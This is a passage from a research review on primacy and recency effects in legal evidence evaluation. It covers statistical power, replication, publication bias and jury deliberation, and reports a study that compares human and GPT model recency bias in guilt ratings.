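Of the courtroom experiments in the first table, only those by Engel and colleagues and by Marshall had enough participants to reliably detect a 20-point gap. None had enough to reliably detect a 10-point gap when verdicts are evenly split.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 40 people in each order, a gap must reach about 22 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, any study of that size that detects it will overstate it at least fourfold. Qiao and Lagnado's estimate of 28 points may be too high for this reason, even if the recency effect is real.

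Detecting an order effect takes fewer people with ratings than with verdicts, because ratings record small changes in belief that leave the verdict the same. A study would need about 90 people in each order to detect a difference as large as the one in Maegherman's ratings. The greater sensitivity of ratings could by itself explain why some experiments find an order effect on ratings but not on verdicts.

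### Attempts to repeat the findings

Attempts to replicate order effects have had mixed results. Hovland and Mandell repeated Lund's experiment and found no consistent primacy effect. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham did not find the recency effect that Bergus and colleagues had reported among physicians, but they had presented the information differently, which may explain the discrepancy. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, Heard's team also suggested that Bergus's request for an initial judgment may have given the physicians an anchor. Furnham replicated Anderson's recency effect with legal evidence.

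In recent experiments with one incriminating and one exonerating item, the evidence seen last had more influence on overall judgments of guilt. Maegherman and colleagues found this in their own study and report the same result from Price and Dahl (2014), who used an alibi and an eyewitness, and Charman and colleagues (2016), who used an alibi and DNA.

The three studies had different results on how order affects people's evaluation of individual items. Charman and colleagues found that the first item changed how people evaluated the next one, as in predecisional distortion. Price and Dahl found that strong evidence seen last changed how people evaluated the individual items. The students in Maegherman's study rated the evidence as equally important whatever its position, but they gave these ratings only at the end, and importance is not the same as reliability or strength.

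Wojciechowski and colleagues tested a wider range of cases and people. Polish judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people without legal training read summaries of real criminal cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part. All four groups showed a recency effect, with no evidence that the professionals were less affected. With only about 120 participants in total, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

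Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) report the average ratings from that study in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*. They also gave the same six cases to two OpenAI models. The table shows how much higher the final guilt rating (on a scale from 1 to 10) was when the incriminating part came last.

| Judge | One rating at the end | A rating after each part |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
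| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The recency effect was about 9% of the scale when people gave one rating and 20% when they also gave one halfway through. These are standardised differences of about 0.3 and 0.6. Each person judged several cases, so these results are less likely to depend on one unusual story than the results of single-case experiments.

The increase after a halfway rating is harder to reconcile with other studies. Engel and colleagues found that asking for a leaning midway made almost no difference. Qiao and Lagnado's block group also judged guilt after each side's evidence, but their final ratings differed by only about 5 points out of 100. As a share of the scale, the gap among the Polish participants was about four times as large. The studies used different cases, questions and participants, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

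GPT-5.2 still showed a recency effect, but a much smaller one than GPT-4o. Instructions to be careful had inconsistent results. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason thoroughly reduced its recency effect by 0.32 points on average, while telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its recency effect by 0.39 points.

Reviews of this field often list results by whether they show primacy or recency. Engel and colleagues write that primacy matters more than recency in most settings, but call the legal findings "rather mixed". Devine and colleagues' review of 206 studies of deliberating juries is also a narrative review and gives no average size for the order effect. Counting the studies on each side would not settle the question, because a study of 40 people would count as much as one of 400.

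### Why studies find opposite effects

Chance and selective publication could produce a literature with both primacy and recency effects even if order made no difference. If 100 laboratories each tested 40 people in each order and there were no true effect, about five would find a significant one, split roughly evenly between primacy and recency. If journals published only those five results, every published effect would be at least 22 percentage points. If the true effect were 5 points of recency, six or seven laboratories would find significant recency and about one would find significant primacy.

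Measuring several outcomes makes this worse. A researcher who tests the verdict, the rating of guilt, the rating of each item and the participant's confidence has four chances to find a significant effect. If the four tests were independent, about 19 of the 100 laboratories would find at least one by chance. The outcomes are usually correlated, which lowers the figure, but the researcher can still choose which one to emphasise. In Charman's experiment, for example, this choice could change the conclusion, because the influence of early evidence on later items looks like primacy while the overall judgments of guilt show recency.

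Two laboratories could also find opposite order effects without either being wrong, if they happened to recruit different kinds of people. Saul Kassin and colleagues (1990) showed people an ambiguous piece of evidence and placed one side's explanation before or after it. According to Engel and colleagues, an explanation given beforehand had more influence on people who enjoy thinking hard, while one given afterwards had more influence on people who don't. Haugtvedt and Wegener found a similar pattern when they varied how relevant the topic was to participants.

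If small samples and selective publication explain the mixed results, effects should be smaller in larger studies and in preregistered ones, and repeating a design should often remove or reverse the effect. If the circumstances determine whether primacy or recency occurs, a design that produces primacy should keep producing it, including in large samples. Experiments that randomly assign the supposed cause, such as the response mode, should also find that it changes the size or direction of the effect.

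The evidence that step-by-step judgment produces recency fits this second pattern fairly well. Anderson, Furnham, and Qiao and Lagnado all found recency, as did Kerstholt and Jackson when participants gave a probability of guilt after every witness statement. Selective publication is also a poor explanation for Maegherman's result, because the researchers predicted primacy and reported recency. Engel and colleagues' effect is about four times its standard error, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance in a single test.

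It is harder to show that response mode changes verdicts. Qiao and Lagnado's two groups had gaps of about 28 and 10 points. If both gaps were recency effects, they differ by 18 points, with a margin of error of about 30. An experiment would need 784 people, 196 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two order effects. That is four times as many as it would need to detect a single 20-point effect.

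Evidence for primacy is weaker when the order of the two sides' whole cases is reversed. Stone's 1969 result is harder to interpret because the prosecution made a final plea. Tetlock's experiment is more informative about moderators because he varied accountability as well as order, and found that accountability could remove the primacy effect.

### Strong evidence

Order should change fewer verdicts when the evidence strongly favors one side. Suppose a side's odds of winning are twice as high when it is heard last as when it is heard first. In an evenly balanced case, it would win 58.6% of verdicts when heard last and 41.4% when heard first, a gap of 17.2 points. If it would win 90% of verdicts without any order effect, it would win 92.7% when heard last and 86.4% when heard first, a gap of 6.3 points.

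The belief-adjustment model makes a similar prediction for a strong case against a weak one, because in the model the size of the recency effect is the product of the two strengths. In McKenzie's experiment, which set a strong prosecution against a weak defence, the gap in ratings was only 3 points. But this comparison is between experiments that used different cases. A better test would be to strengthen one side's evidence in the same case and measure the order effect again.

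The strength of the evidence also has to be apparent to the judge. In Engel and colleagues' study, the evidence against Hans was overwhelming when combined mathematically, yet order still had a large effect on the verdicts.

Across the six Polish cases, the content of the case mattered more than the order of the arguments. A rough calculation from Bessis and colleagues' test statistics suggests that differences between cases accounted for about 4 times as much of the variation in people's ratings as order did. The ratio was about 7 for GPT-4o and about 125 for GPT-5.2.

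Devine and colleagues list the strength of the evidence among the factors that consistently affect jury decisions. They also report that trial judges agreed with the jury's verdict in 78% of the roughly 3,500 trials that Kalven and Zeisel studied. This suggests that the evidence in many trials fairly clearly favors one side, although judges and juries heard the two sides in the same order and would sometimes agree by chance.

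### Longer trials

Order effects could be larger in longer cases, up to a point. In the belief-adjustment model, if every item has a strength of 0.1, the recency effect is 4 points with two items on each side, 12 points with four and 22 points with six, because each added item strengthens its side's block. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to become less sensitive to new items in a long series, which would eventually reverse the trend.

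The experiments fit the early part of this pattern. Maegherman's students saw four items and showed no clear order effect on verdicts. Qiao and Lagnado's step-by-step group saw eight items and Engel and colleagues' participants saw about twelve, and both groups showed large recency effects. But the three experiments used different cases and procedures, so they are weak evidence about how the number of items changes the effect.

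None of these tasks lasted long enough to resemble a trial. Qiao and Lagnado's took about nine minutes and Engel and colleagues' about 45. Miller and Campbell's experiment, which put a week between the two sides, suggests that longer gaps favour the side heard last if the verdict follows immediately, so order effects may not fade just because a trial takes longer.

### Deliberation

No experiment in the first table asked participants to deliberate. Discussion might weaken a recency effect by reminding jurors of evidence they heard early in the trial. But every juror hears the sides in the same order, so if they all give too much weight to the last speaker, there may be nobody to disagree.

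Majority pressure could also make the effect larger or smaller, depending on how close the case is. In a close case it would magnify the effect, as in the earlier example of story order. But if order raises an individual juror's chance of favouring conviction from 80% to 90%, the chance that 12 randomly chosen jurors have a majority for conviction on the first ballot rises only from 98% to almost 100%, so deliberation would nearly eliminate the effect of order on the verdict.

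Devine and colleagues note that many mock jury studies did not analyze jury verdicts, typically because the samples were small or the verdicts varied too little. Researchers would need 98 juries in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap in conviction rates when about half of juries convict. With 12 people on each jury, that is 2,352 participants.
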